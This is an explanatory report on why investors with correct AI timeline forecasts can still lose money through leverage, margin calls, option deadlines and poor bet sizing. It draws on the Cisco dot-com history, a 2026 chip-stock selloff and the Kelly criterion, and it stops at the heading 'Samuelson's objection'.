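# Can investors with correct AI timeline forecasts stay solvent until they are proved right?

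## Being right about AI and being early in the market

Some investors trade shares based on a timeline forecast, a prediction of when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a stated level of capability or economic effect. If they expect faster progress than other people do, they can buy shares in companies that stand to gain, such as chipmakers, at prices that do not yet reflect that progress. Even with a correct forecast, they have to hold the shares until other investors come to agree with them, and an investor who borrowed to buy the shares may not be able to wait that long.

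The practical problem for an investor with a correct forecast is holding the shares until the price rises. Suppose a fund has $100 million of its own money, and its manager expects a $100 share to triple in price within three years. The manager borrows another $300 million and buys four million shares. In the first year the price drops to $75. The shares are now worth $300 million, which is what the fund owes, so the lender sells them and keeps the proceeds, and the fund has nothing left. Two years later the price is $300. A buyer who had invested the same $100 million without borrowing would have tripled it. If the lender had waited, the fund would have been worth $900 million before interest.

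### Borrowed money, short sales and options

A fund's equity is its assets minus its debts, and its leverage is its total assets divided by its equity. The fund in the example started with $400 million of shares and $300 million of debt, so it had $100 million of equity and 4x leverage. (Press reports sometimes divide only the borrowing by equity, which would give 3x.) At 4x, a 1% move in the shares changes equity by 4%, and a 25% fall reduces it to zero. Leverage also rises when share prices fall, even if the fund borrows nothing more. After a 10% fall, the fund has $360 million of shares, $300 million of debt and $60 million of equity, so its leverage is 6x.

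Individuals can borrow in much the same way through a margin account, in which a stockbroker lends cash and holds the securities as collateral. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gives an example in its *Investor Bulletin* on these accounts. Someone buys a $50 share with $25 of their own cash and $25 borrowed from the broker. If the share rises to $75, the buyer makes 100% on the cash, compared with 50% for someone who paid in full. If it falls to $15, the buyer loses the $25 and still owes the broker $10 plus interest.

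Short selling is a bet that a price will fall. The investor borrows a share from a broker, sells it for $100 and later has to buy one back to return it. Buying it back at $60 leaves a profit of $40, while buying it back at $250 leaves a loss of $150, and the potential loss is unlimited because the price can keep rising. An investor who thinks AI will ruin some line of business might short the companies in it, and could be right about their fate even if their shares kept rising for years first.

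The economics site Econlib (2009) illustrated the short seller's difficulty with an example. An investor with $100,000 knows with near certainty that a market now at 100 will end up at 50. Each year, the market is equally likely to rise 20% or drop straight to 50. If the investor shorts 1,000 units and holds, four rises in a row, a one-in-sixteen chance, would take the market to about 207 and the loss past $100,000, even though the forecast was sure to come true eventually. Econlib suggested making smaller short sales repeatedly.

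Buying options lets an investor bet on a share price without borrowing, but the bet has a deadline. A call option gives its buyer the right to buy a share at a fixed price until a fixed date, and a put option gives the right to sell. For example, an investor might pay $10 for the right to buy a share at $120 during the next year. If the price stays below $120 all year, the investor loses the $10, however high the price goes afterwards, but can never lose more than that. Selling options is far more dangerous, and the SEC warns that some option-selling strategies can lose investors more than they put in.

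### When the lender can sell

A margin call is a lender's demand for more cash or collateral after a position has lost value. In the United States, Federal Reserve rules let an ordinary investor borrow up to half the purchase price of a share, which is leverage of 2x. After the purchase, FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, requires equity of at least 25% of the securities' current value, which caps leverage at 4x. Many brokers require 30% to 40%, and a 40% requirement caps leverage at 2.5x. Hedge funds can often negotiate to borrow more than an individual could from prime brokers, which are banks that lend them money and securities and hold their positions as collateral.

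The size of fall that brings a margin call follows from two numbers, the starting leverage *L* and the required share of equity *m*. The debt is a fraction 1 − 1/*L* of the purchase price and does not shrink. The call comes once that debt has grown to 1 − *m* of what the shares are now worth, which happens after a fall of

1 − (1 − 1/*L*) / (1 − *m*).

| Starting leverage | Fall that takes all the equity | Fall that brings a call at 25% | Fall that brings a call at 40% |
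|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 67% | 56% | 44% |
| 2x | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| 3x | 33% | 11% | already over the limit |
| 4x | 25% | any fall at all | already over the limit |

Under the 25% rule, the fund in the opening example would have received its first margin call on its first bad day, long before the price reached $75.

The two right-hand columns also matter because the broker can move an investor from one to the other. The SEC describes an account with $16,000 of securities and an $8,000 loan. The securities fall to $12,000, leaving $4,000 of equity. That is enough if the broker requires 25%, or $3,000, but if it requires 40%, or $4,800, the investor has to find $800. FINRA's *Know What Triggers a Margin Call* lists an increase in the broker's requirement as a separate trigger, alongside a fall in the account's value and new purchases that the investor lacks the cash to cover. A call can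 arrive on a day when the price has not moved. Brokers may raise the requirement when a share starts to swing widely from day to day, which is often when its holders have just lost money.

An investor without spare cash has to sell shares worth more than the margin call. By FINRA's arithmetic, meeting a $6,000 call on shares with a 40% margin requirement takes $15,000 of sales, because each dollar of sales reduces the required equity by only 40 cents. The investor then misses any later recovery in the price of the shares sold.

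Brokers revalue accounts at current market prices at least once a day, regardless of what the investor expects the shares to be worth in three years. FINRA now requires investors to keep enough equity in the account throughout the trading day, rather than only at the close. The rule took effect on June 4, 2026, according to the SEC, and brokers that need more time have until October 20, 2027 to comply. A fund with 4x leverage loses 8% of its equity if its holdings fall 2% by lunchtime.

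Brokers can also sell a borrower's holdings without making a margin call first, and they choose which holdings to sell. According to FINRA's *2264. Margin Disclosure Statement*, a broker that has given the borrower a specific date to pay can still sell before that date.

### Three dates

An investor's timeline forecast covers only the technology date, when AI reaches the stated level. The investor also faces a price date, when market prices come to reflect that, and a cash date, when a lender demands money.

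The price date can fall years before the technology date if enough other investors see the change coming, or well after it if they doubt that the change will bring profits. This gap may be widest for transformative AI (AI that changes the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did), since people disagree about when it will come and who would earn money from it. The cash date depends on the terms of the loan and on every price along the way, including falls unrelated to AI. In the opening example, the cash date came in year one and the price date in year three. An investor with no debts or short positions has no cash date set by lenders. For a fund that does have one, it can come suddenly. Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund, for example, lost most of its value in July 2026, as Stanciuc reported in *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value* (2026).

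Traders have an old saying about running out of cash before prices prove you right: "The market can stay irrational longer than you can stay solvent." It is usually credited to the economist John Maynard Keynes, almost certainly wrongly. *Quotable Keynes*, a page on Northwestern University's website, links it to a losing bet against the German mark in 1920. But in *Keynes*, a 2011 column in The Wall Street Journal, Jason Zweig reported that Keynes's biographer Robert Skidelsky thought the line apocryphal, and that Donald Moggridge, another leading Keynes scholar, knew of no evidence for it. Zweig offered ten dollars to the first reader with a primary source. Eight years later, Ritholtz (2019), in *Assume Nothing; Question Everything; Verify All*, found no sign that anyone had collected.

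The earliest firmly dated appearance of the line in print is in the financial analyst A. Gary Shilling's *Forbes* column of February 15, 1993, which the quotation site WIST (2017) quotes as "Markets can remain irrational a lot longer than you and I can remain solvent." Shilling may well have been repeating an existing saying. Zweig, who worked at *Forbes* then, remembered hearing it around the office in the late 1980s. *Business Week* may also have printed it in 1992, already attributed to Keynes, but the date of that issue is uncertain.

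### How far behind the forecasts were

This matters little unless some people can forecast AI better than the crowd. Recent experience suggests that some could have, and that the crowd mostly underestimated progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it, and what they expected in six months tended to take between six and 18.

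Many of the forecasts came from LEAP, a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys. Todd joined it in August 2025 and was more optimistic about progress than most of its members.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
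| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, as measured by the research group METR | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Passed in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Solving an open mathematics problem of the rank of the Millennium Prize problems | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

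Todd had expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% in 2030, but they did so more than three years earlier. On the mathematics prize problems, the researchers' median forecast was off by 28 years. Todd had put the chance at 7% by December 2027 and later called that estimate "woefully off". Todd gives two reasons for these errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, but in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster pace would last, so many of Todd's forecasts assumed a pace between the old and the new. Todd had also treated a rise in test scores from 2% to 4% as a gain of just two points, although on a steady exponential trend it is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%.

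Todd made only a handful of formal forecasts and chose which of other people's to discuss, so the scoring is more suggestive than systematic. But the Forecasting Research Institute had reached a similar conclusion about older tests. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that both groups had underestimated progress on three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. By the spring of 2026, LEAP's members had raised their expectations of AI's impact, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

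However, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts in a separate survey were close to the actual end-of-2025 results on most tests. On FrontierMath, where Todd's forecast was far too low, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The survey's only large error was on Cybench, a test of computer hacking, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

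Forecasters also did well on the broad economy. Most of them, including Todd, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. An investor who predicted the test scores but assumed the whole economy would move with them would have been right about the technology but wrong about much of what a portfolio might depend on. Revenue at the AI companies exceeded the forecasts, which is better news for investors, although Todd's median guess of $225 billion for the leading developers by the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

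A few forecasters expected progress too soon, and their case is the most instructive for anyone trading with borrowed money. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, described AI automating its own research and reaching superintelligence within about two and a half years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, put actual progress on its numerical measures at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later revised that to about 75%. Todd ranks the scenario among the most accurate forecasts of the period. Even so, at 75% of the pace, a development that the scenario places twelve months ahead takes sixteen, so one-year options on it would expire four months too soon.

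## Why a correct forecast can still be the wrong trade

An investor with a correct timeline forecast still needs several other things to go right to make money from it. Once the technology exists, customers have to pay for it. The companies whose shares the investor owns must keep enough of that money, instead of losing it to competitors or passing it on to customers as lower prices. The investor must buy before the share price reflects those gains. The price then has to rise before the investor's loan comes due or option expires.

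Each step may look likely on its own, but the chances multiply. The table uses made-up numbers to show how quickly confidence shrinks.

| Step | Chance, if the earlier steps succeed | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| AI reaches the stated level by year X | 80% | 80% |
| Demand follows | 80% | 64% |
| The chosen companies keep the gains | 60% | 38% |
| Today's price does not already include them | 50% | 19% |
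| The price rises before the position expires | 60% | 12% |

An investor with these numbers is 80% sure of the technology but only 12% sure of making a profit. Becoming certain about the technology would raise the chance of profit to 14%, while becoming certain that the shares are too cheap would raise it to 23%. Even if every step had a 90% chance, the chance of profit would be only 59%.

A 12% chance can be worth taking if the payoff is large enough. If failure costs the whole stake, the investor breaks even when success returns about 8.7 times the stake. An option might return that much, but a large company's shares rarely will. Shares bought without borrowing, though, seldom lose everything when a step fails.

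Multiplying the probabilities of each step can also make an investor too pessimistic. Very capable AI and strong demand for it tend to come together, so demand should be more likely once very capable AI exists. Someone who estimates the steps separately will probably miss this. The chain also leaves out other ways to profit, such as investor enthusiasm that lifts the shares years before the technology arrives.

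### Cisco and the fibre companies

In early 2000, an investor could have correctly predicted that the internet would spread throughout the economy, and bought shares in Cisco, which makes the routers and switches that carry internet traffic. According to CNBC's *Cisco's stock closes at record for first time since dot-com peak* (2025), the shares closed at $80.06 on March 27, 2000, and did not close higher until December 10, 2025, when they reached $80.25. That is a gain of 0.2% in more than 25 years, before dividends.

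Cisco's shares lost nearly 90% of their value by late 2002, Sherwood News reported. According to Fortune (2026), the company's market value fell from over $500 billion in March 2000 to about $60 billion in October 2002. An investor who bought at the peak with 2x leverage would have faced a margin call once the shares fell to about $53, assuming a 25% maintenance requirement.

Internet traffic kept growing fast throughout the crash. But Cisco's sales depended on how much new equipment its customers installed each year, and that can fall while traffic rises. The boom in network building slowed in late 2000 and early 2001. Cisco's sales shrank in both its 2002 and 2003 fiscal years instead of growing at 35%.

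Companies that laid fibre-optic cable did even worse, because they had borrowed heavily to build far more capacity than the traffic needed. Global Crossing, which owned a worldwide network of undersea cables, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002. WorldCom, one of the largest carriers of internet traffic, followed in July, after an accounting fraud came to light. Shares in both companies had traded at around $60 in 1999 and became worthless. The cables remained in place, and customers got cheap capacity.

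Even a company whose profits grow as predicted can be a bad purchase. If a share costs 60 times the company's yearly profit per share, and that profit triples but investors will then pay only 20 times profit, the share price will be the same as before. The investor needs profits to grow faster than other investors expect, and a timeline forecast alone does not show what they expect.

### A model in which success lowers prices

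*Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) showed how stock prices could rise and fall as they did in the dot-com boom and crash even if every investor were rational and the technology succeeded. Many economists have instead explained that episode as a mania. *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (Advisor Perspectives, 2025) applied Pástor and Veronesi's analysis to AI shares.

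In the model, a few small companies use a new technology while the rest of the economy keeps the old one. Nobody knows how much the new technology would change average productivity. Investors start with an estimate of zero, with a standard deviation of four percentage points a year, and improve it by watching the small companies. After eight years, they decide whether the whole economy should switch. Switching is irreversible and costs a tenth of the economy's capital, so they switch only if they expect a gain of about four percentage points or more.

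Good news about the technology raises the small companies' expected profits, which pushes up their share prices. But it also makes it more likely that the whole economy will come to depend on the technology. Once it does, a disappointment would hurt these shares along with everything else investors own, whereas before then it would hardly affect their total wealth. Investors demand a higher return for that risk, so they pay less for the shares today. The effect on profits is stronger at first, but the effect of risk usually dominates as the economy gets closer to depending on the technology.

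The second effect can be very large. Suppose the expected productivity gain is right at the threshold when the decision comes. The small companies' shares are then worth less if the economy switches than if it does not, by a factor of

e^(−γ*A*²*s*²),

where γ measures investors' aversion to risk, *s* is the remaining uncertainty about the productivity gain, and *A* is roughly the number of years over which the gain would build up. With the paper's main parameters, γ is 4, *A* is about 18 and *s* is about 0.035, so the shares are worth about 80% less if the economy switches.

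Pástor and Veronesi simulated this economy 50,000 times, and the technology was adopted in only about 2% of the runs. In those runs, the ratio of the small companies' market value to their book value (the capital invested in them) rose and then fell. On the average path, it fell by 2.9 over five years. In one in ten of these runs, the fall took less than 2.6 years.

Investors in the model never expect this fall. Across all the runs, including those where the technology fails, they earn a fair return for the risk. The losses appear only in hindsight, in the runs where the technology succeeded. An investor who knew from the start that the economy would adopt the technology should therefore plan to sell the shares well before it did.

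As evidence, Pástor and Veronesi point to the Nasdaq, whose volatility tripled between 1997 and 2002 while its tendency to move with the wider market doubled. Both measures peaked in 2002, the year prices were lowest. They found a similar pattern in American railway shares before 1857, around when they think the economy adopted railways on a large scale.

However, the price fall may depend on a simplification. Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, reran the model using its original code and found that prices fall when the economy has a single, fixed date on which to adopt the technology or give it up forever. Just before that date, a little good news can switch the decision from never adopting to adopting immediately, so the extra risk arrives all at once. In another version from the original paper, adoption can happen at any time, the risk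 builds up gradually, and share prices rise throughout the revolution. The ratio of market value to book value still falls, but only because book value grows faster than the share price.

Gutierrez and Ready also tested the model against the dot-com crash. If the model explained the crash, prices should have fallen while profits were still improving, but internet companies' profitability fell sharply along with their share prices. Cisco's shrinking sales are also more consistent with falling profitability than with the model. The model shows that share prices can fall even when a technology succeeds, but it probably does not explain the dot-com crash, which is the case it is best known for.

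### Falling chip stocks in autumn 2026

Shares in AI hardware suppliers were falling steeply within weeks of AI's record results in mathematics in September 2026. The PHLX Semiconductor Index, the main index of chip stocks, lost more than 10% in both October and November, its first two such months in a row since 2008 (Ehsan, *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*, 2026). It closed at 9,362 on December 4, down 36% from its June 22 record of 14,635 (Ehsan, *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%*, 2026).

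Much of the damage came in a few sessions.

| Date | Chip index | Nasdaq Composite | News that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 5 | −12.25% | −5.5% | Fears that Democratic election victories would restrict data centers |
| November 20 | −10.73% | −5.28% | Reports that the SEC was examining Nvidia's accounting |
| December 4 | −6.40% | −2.37% | Reports of flat revenue at OpenAI and a late filing by Nvidia |

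On November 5, investors were reacting to midterm elections in which voters had backed candidates and ballot measures to curb data centers. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reported a UBS estimate that pauses in construction could threaten about 30% of the US data center capacity due in 2028. Dan Ives, a usually optimistic analyst, now expected growth in the technology companies' capital spending to peak in 2027 rather than in 2028 or 2029. But he still expected the largest companies to spend over $1 trillion in 2027, according to Oreskovic's *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (2026). An investor who had counted on growth peaking later could therefore lose money while the building continued.

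Reuters also found investors worried about returns on AI spending, and about whether smaller data center companies could still borrow after interest rates rose in late summer. Shares in two of them, CoreWeave and Nebius, had lost at least half their value since October 6, when the Nasdaq Composite reached its record. Ted Parkhill, who runs an investment firm, said the market was moving "from the promise of AI to the price of AI." He had no doubt that AI would transform the world in the long run, but did not think every AI share was correctly priced.

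Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell 14% on November 20. That took its loss since October 6 to more than 40%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens* (2026). An inquiry into one company's accounts is not evidence of how fast AI is advancing, but anyone who held Nvidia shares because of a timeline forecast still lost money when they fell.

The news on December 4 was about demand. OpenAI ended November with annualized revenue of about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its own target. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) reported a muted response to its latest model, GPT-6.2. Two months is too short to establish a trend, and OpenAI's customers may have moved to another developer. Still, OpenAI was missing its target even though the technology was improving faster than most forecasters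 had expected.

Explanations of a single day's trading are partly guesswork, since nobody surveys all the sellers. But the reasons investors gave were mostly about politics, finance and sales, and none was a slowdown in AI research.

### Is AI a bubble?

Economists usually call something a bubble when its price exceeds what its expected future profits justify. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) splits the price into a fundamental value, based on those profits, and a bubble component, based on the hope of reselling for more. Investors can observe only the total, so anyone who claims to have found a bubble has to estimate the fundamental value first, and may have left out a real source of future growth.

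Because no single test can show whether AI stocks are in a bubble, Wang and Chen propose combining several kinds of evidence for each part of the AI industry. They would first map how much each company depends on AI, then compare its stock price with its estimated fundamental value. They would use statistical tests to detect prices that grow explosively or speed up in the pattern typical of past bubbles. Finally, they would measure hype, partly by how many new shares companies issue, and assess whether spending on data centers is likely to pay for itself.

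Wang and Chen concluded from the evidence available in May 2026 that AI was a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics". They saw the greatest danger in highly valued private AI developers, application companies with thin profits, and speculative data center projects. They considered the largest listed suppliers of AI infrastructure much better supported because they had high profit margins and fast-growing sales. Nvidia, for example, had just reported quarterly revenue of $81.6 billion, including $75.2 billion from data centers.

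Nvidia's shares fell by more than 40% that autumn anyway. The diagnosis could still have been right, because a share price can fall below fundamental value. But being right would have done little to protect an investor who had borrowed to buy the shares. Wang and Chen also cite earlier research which found that industries whose shares had risen very sharply were more likely to crash afterwards, but did not necessarily have lower average returns. An investor without debts might reasonably accept those odds, but a crash could wipe out one with 3x leverage even if the shares later recovered.

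Gutierrez and Ready tracked the companies held by five large AI-focused funds from October 2022 to December 2025. The companies' share prices and their profits relative to book value both rose much faster than those of other listed companies. This is evidence that the boom was not driven by hope alone, although the data stop before the falls of 2026.

### The case that prices catch up

Some investors would reply that these problems only cause delay, and that share prices eventually reflect AI's capabilities. The years from 2022 to 2025 support this view, since AI companies' profits and share prices rose together as the technology improved. Even after the crash, the chip index on December 2 was still 35.9% above its level at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index Retains 35.9% 2026 Gain After Dec. 2 Drop* (2026). Even Cisco eventually recovered, and in May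 2026 its shares reached $119.36, almost 50% above their 2000 peak.

This is a good argument for owning AI shares in general, but it is weaker for any particular company or date. Cisco's rise to $119.36 over 26 years was a gain of about 1.5% a year before dividends, and Global Crossing's shareholders never recovered their losses. Betting on which companies AI will hurt is no easier. The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not* notes that the Situational Awareness fund lost money betting against software companies such as Adobe.

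In 2026, the purchase date mattered as much as the forecast. An investor who bought the chip index without borrowing at the end of 2025 was up 32% by December 4, while one with the same forecast who bought on June 22 was down 36%. With 2x leverage, the June buyer would have lost 72% of their own money and, under a 25% maintenance requirement, would already have faced a margin call.

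## How much to stake when the forecast is right

Suppose an investor has worked through every step in that chain and has an edge, meaning the position's expected return is higher than the return on cash. The investor still has to decide how much to stake. Someone who stakes too little gains little from the forecast, but staking too much loses money in the long run, even if every bet is favourable.

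### Kelly's gambler

The standard rule for sizing a favourable bet comes from John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956), he described a gambler who receives baseball results over a private wire while he can still bet on the games at even odds. If the wire is always right, the gambler should bet all his money each time, doubling it with every game.

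Kelly then supposed that the wire is sometimes wrong. Betting everything still produces the highest average wealth, but the first error leaves the gambler with nothing. If the wire is right 60% of the time, ten all-in bets multiply average wealth by about six, but the gambler has only a one in 165 chance of having any money left.

So Kelly had the gambler bet a fixed fraction *f* of current wealth each time. A win multiplies wealth by 1 + *f* and a loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*. If *p* is the chance of winning and *q* the chance of losing, then over many bets wealth grows at an average rate per bet of

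*p* log(1 + *f*) + *q* log(1 − *f*).

This rate is highest when staking slightly more would add as much growth through wins as it removes through losses. That happens when *p*/(1 + *f*) = *q*/(1 − *f*), which gives *f* = *p* − *q*. With a 60% chance of winning, the gambler should bet 20% of current wealth.

For a bet that pays a profit of *b* dollars per dollar staked, a win multiplies wealth by 1 + *bf*, and the same calculation gives the Kelly fraction:

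*f* = *p* − *q*/*b*.

Edward Thorp, a mathematician who used Kelly's rule at blackjack and later in the securities markets, sets out this version in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market* (2006).

The investor in the last section was 80% sure of the technology but had only a 12% chance of a profit. Suppose a winning option would earn that investor a profit of $10 per dollar staked. The expected profit is about 32 cents per dollar, but the Kelly fraction is only 3.2% of the investor's wealth. If the investor mistakenly used 80% as the chance of winning, the Kelly formula would give a stake of 78% of their wealth, and they would lose that entire stake about seven times in eight.

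Kelly's rule applies only if the gambler can reinvest winnings and vary the size of the bets. Kelly gave the example of a gambler whose wife allows him to bet one dollar a week and not reinvest his winnings. That gambler should put the dollar on whichever bet has the highest expected return.

### What volatility costs

Share prices can move by any amount, so an investor needs a version of the rule that handles more than two outcomes. That version starts from the fact that price swings reduce growth. A share that rises 50% and then falls 50% turns $100 into $75, although its average return over the two periods is zero. A rise and a fall of the same size σ multiply wealth by 1 − σ², so swings reduce growth by about σ²/2 per period.

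Leverage of *f* multiplies the investor's edge by *f*. It also makes each swing *f* times as large, which multiplies the cost of the swings by *f*². By dividing the year into smaller and smaller steps, Thorp showed that wealth grows faster than cash by

*f*μ − *f*²σ²/2

a year, where μ is the edge and σ is the volatility, the standard deviation of yearly returns. Growth is highest at *f* = μ/σ², where volatility already cancels half of what the edge brings in. At twice that leverage it cancels all of it, and beyond that point wealth shrinks.

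Aaron Brown, a former head of financial market research at the investment firm AQR, applied the rule to AI shares in *Hedge fund's 439% return should have been the warning* (2026). He assumed that a concentrated AI portfolio had a 40% edge and 50% volatility. The best leverage is then 0.4/0.5², or 1.6x. The table uses the formula to compare other choices. Wealth starts at 1 and is measured against the same money kept in cash.

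| Leverage | Growth rate a year | Median wealth after three years | Average wealth after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8x | 0.24 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| 1x | 0.275 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| 1.6x | 0.32 | 2.6 | 6.8 |
| 3.2x | 0 | 1.0 | 47 |
| 4x | −0.40 | 0.3 | 122 |

A growth rate of 0.32 multiplies median wealth by e^0.32, or 1.38, each year. Halving the leverage from 1.6x to 0.8x keeps three quarters of that growth rate, while doubling it to 3.2x reduces the rate to zero. At 4x, median wealth falls by a third each year, even though the forecast is right and the edge is still 40%.

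Average wealth at 4x leverage nevertheless grows almost fivefold each year, because a few investors make very large gains. Only about 4% of investors would do as well as the average after three years. An investor at 4x has a 42% chance of being ahead of cash after the first year, so one good year is little evidence that the leverage was sensible.

The formula assumes that prices never jump, that trading is free, and that the investor trades constantly to keep leverage the same. The fund at the start of the report had 4x leverage, and a 10% fall in its shares raised that to 6x. To get back to 4x, it would have had to sell $120 million of its $360 million of shares at the lower price. Thorp warned that when investors can't adjust continuously, the resulting danger increases rapidly with leverage.

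Actual AI funds can be much more volatile than Brown's example. The trading newsletter Moontower quoted an estimate by the investor Richard Craib that the Situational Awareness fund's volatility was about 150% a year after leverage. Volatility that high lowers compound growth by about 113 percentage points a year, so the fund's expected return would have had to exceed the return on cash by at least that much to keep its median wealth from shrinking.

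### How rare a 439% half-year should be

Brown used the same example to judge the 439% return that Situational Awareness reported for the first half of 2026. At 1.6x, the best leverage, the example portfolio's expected compound return is 17% per half-year. It would double in six months about once every three years and triple about once in ten years. Brown estimated that it would return 439% in six months less than once a century, and concluded that the fund had been lucky and had probably bet too much.

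The formula supports the suspicion about leverage. A skilled investor using the right leverage, 1.6x, has about a 0.35% chance of a 439% return in any half-year. At 4x the chance is about 9%, although most investors at that leverage eventually lose nearly everything. An investor with no edge would have about a 3% chance at 4x, eight times that of the skilled investor at 1.6x.

The "once a century" estimate depends heavily on the assumed edge. If the edge were 80%, the best leverage would be 3.2x and a 439% half-year would come about once every three years. Brown considered even 40% extremely optimistic, and few investors have sustained an edge close to 80%, but we can't rule out an edge that large from the return alone.

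### When the edge is smaller than it looks

An investor must choose the leverage before knowing the true edge. The next table shows the yearly growth rate for an investor who believes the edge is 40% when the true edge is 20%, 40% or 60%.

| True edge | Half Kelly (0.8x) | Full Kelly (1.6x) | One and a half times Kelly (2.4x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.08 | 0 | −0.24 |
| 40% | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
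| 60% | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.72 |

An investor who stakes the full Kelly fraction but believes their edge is twice its true size gets no growth. This holds for any edge and volatility, because the investor is using twice the best leverage. Thorp observed that bettors in that position suffer increasingly wild swings and usually either quit or become too poor to continue. Underestimating volatility has a similar effect. With a true edge of 40%, leverage of 1.6x also produces no growth if volatility is 71% instead of the expected 50%.

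Many investors therefore use fractional Kelly, staking a fixed part of the Kelly fraction. Half Kelly gives up a quarter of the growth but halves the size of the swings. One and a half times Kelly gives the same growth as half Kelly, with swings three times as large. Varma (2026) wrote in *Trading 000* that professionals stake a half or a quarter of the Kelly fraction because they never know their edge exactly. Varma also reported that AQR co-founder Cliff Asness's advice was to "never go full Kelly".

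Smaller stakes also shorten the wait for a reliable profit. By Thorp's formula, Brown's portfolio would need 25 years at full Kelly to have a 98% chance of being ahead of cash, compared with 11 years at half Kelly. Both waits are long for an investor whose forecast is about the next few years.

Borrowing costs can shrink the edge too. In Thorp's example, the S&P 500 returns 11% a year with 15% volatility and cash earns 6%, so the best leverage is 2.2x. If the investor has to pay 8% to borrow, the best leverage drops to 1.3x. Two percentage points would make little difference to a 40% edge, but most edges are much smaller.

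Thorp thought that investors were more likely to overestimate their edge than to underestimate it. People who search through past prices find patterns that arose by chance, and a method that does work attracts other investors, whose buying removes the opportunity. An investor who bets on an AI forecast faces the second problem, because as more people adopt the forecast and buy the same shares, the investor's past returns improve while the future edge shrinks.

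Past returns are also a poor guide because they give only a rough estimate of an investor's edge. With 50% annual volatility, four years of returns leave a standard error of 25 percentage points on that estimate. It would take 25 years for the difference between a 40% edge and a 20% edge to equal two standard errors. A good record of forecasting AI doesn't solve this problem, since someone can forecast test scores well for years without learning how far share prices will move in response.

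*When a Crystal Ball Isn't Enough to Make You Rich* (2024), by the investment firm Elm Wealth, describes an experiment that illustrates the difference between foreseeing news and foreseeing prices. Elm Wealth gave 118 young adults with training in finance $50 each to trade US shares and government bonds. Before each of 15 trading days, chosen from 2008 to 2022, they saw the front page of the next morning's Wall Street Journal, with the market prices blacked out. They could use leverage of up to 50x on each market and take home up to $100.

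The players guessed the direction of prices correctly only 51.5% of the time. Their average gain was 3.2%, but 45% of them lost money and 16% went bust. They used leverage above 20x on about 30% of the days they traded, and they did not stake more on the trades they were more likely to get right. Elm Wealth calculated that with constant leverage of 6x on shares and 8x on bonds, the players would have earned 10% on average from the same guesses, and none would have gone bust.

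Five veteran traders who played the same game were right 63% of the time and gained 130% on average. They skipped about a third of the possible trades and bet heavily on a few. Five hand-picked traders are too few to show how much of the gain came from sizing and how much from better guesses, though Elm Wealth mostly credited the sizing.

### A coin that lands heads 60% of the time

People also stake badly when they know their edge exactly. Haghani and Dewey (2016), in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, gave 61 people $25 each to bet on a simulated coin for 30 minutes, which allowed about 300 flips. Most were economics or finance students or young professionals at finance firms. The instructions stated in bold that the coin had a 60% chance of landing heads. Players could bet any part of their balance on either side, and they kept their final balance, up to $250. They learned of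 this cap only when they placed a bet that would reach it if it won.

The Kelly fraction for this coin is 20%. In Haghani and Dewey's simulations, a player who always bet 10%, 15% or 20% of the balance on heads had a 95% chance of reaching $250. Always betting 5% or 40% reduced the chance to about 70%.

The actual players did much worse. Only 21% reached the maximum, and 28% went bust, which Haghani and Dewey defined as finishing with less than $2. A third finished with less than they started with. The average payout was $91, whereas steady betting would have earned about $240.

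The players' average bet was 15% of their balance, which is close to ideal, but they alternated between betting far too little and far too much. Eighteen of them bet everything on a single flip. Some doubled their bets after losing, and 29 players bet on tails more than five times. The players who bet on tails most often tended to do so after a run of heads. Only five players had heard of the Kelly rule, and of those, one barely doubled the $25 and another only broke even after about 100 flips.

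Because $25 was little money to most of these players, they may have gambled more freely than they would with their savings. But betting everything was a mistake even for someone who cared only about the average payout. Reaching the maximum by betting everything each time takes four wins in a row, which has a 13% chance, so the strategy pays about $32 on average. A player who goes bust early also loses the remaining bets, which with this coin were worth far more than the original $25.

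An AI investor has a harder task than these players, because the investor isn't told the odds and a single timeline forecast provides far fewer than 300 independent bets. Buying ten AI shares doesn't help much if the same news moves all ten.

### Samuelson's objection

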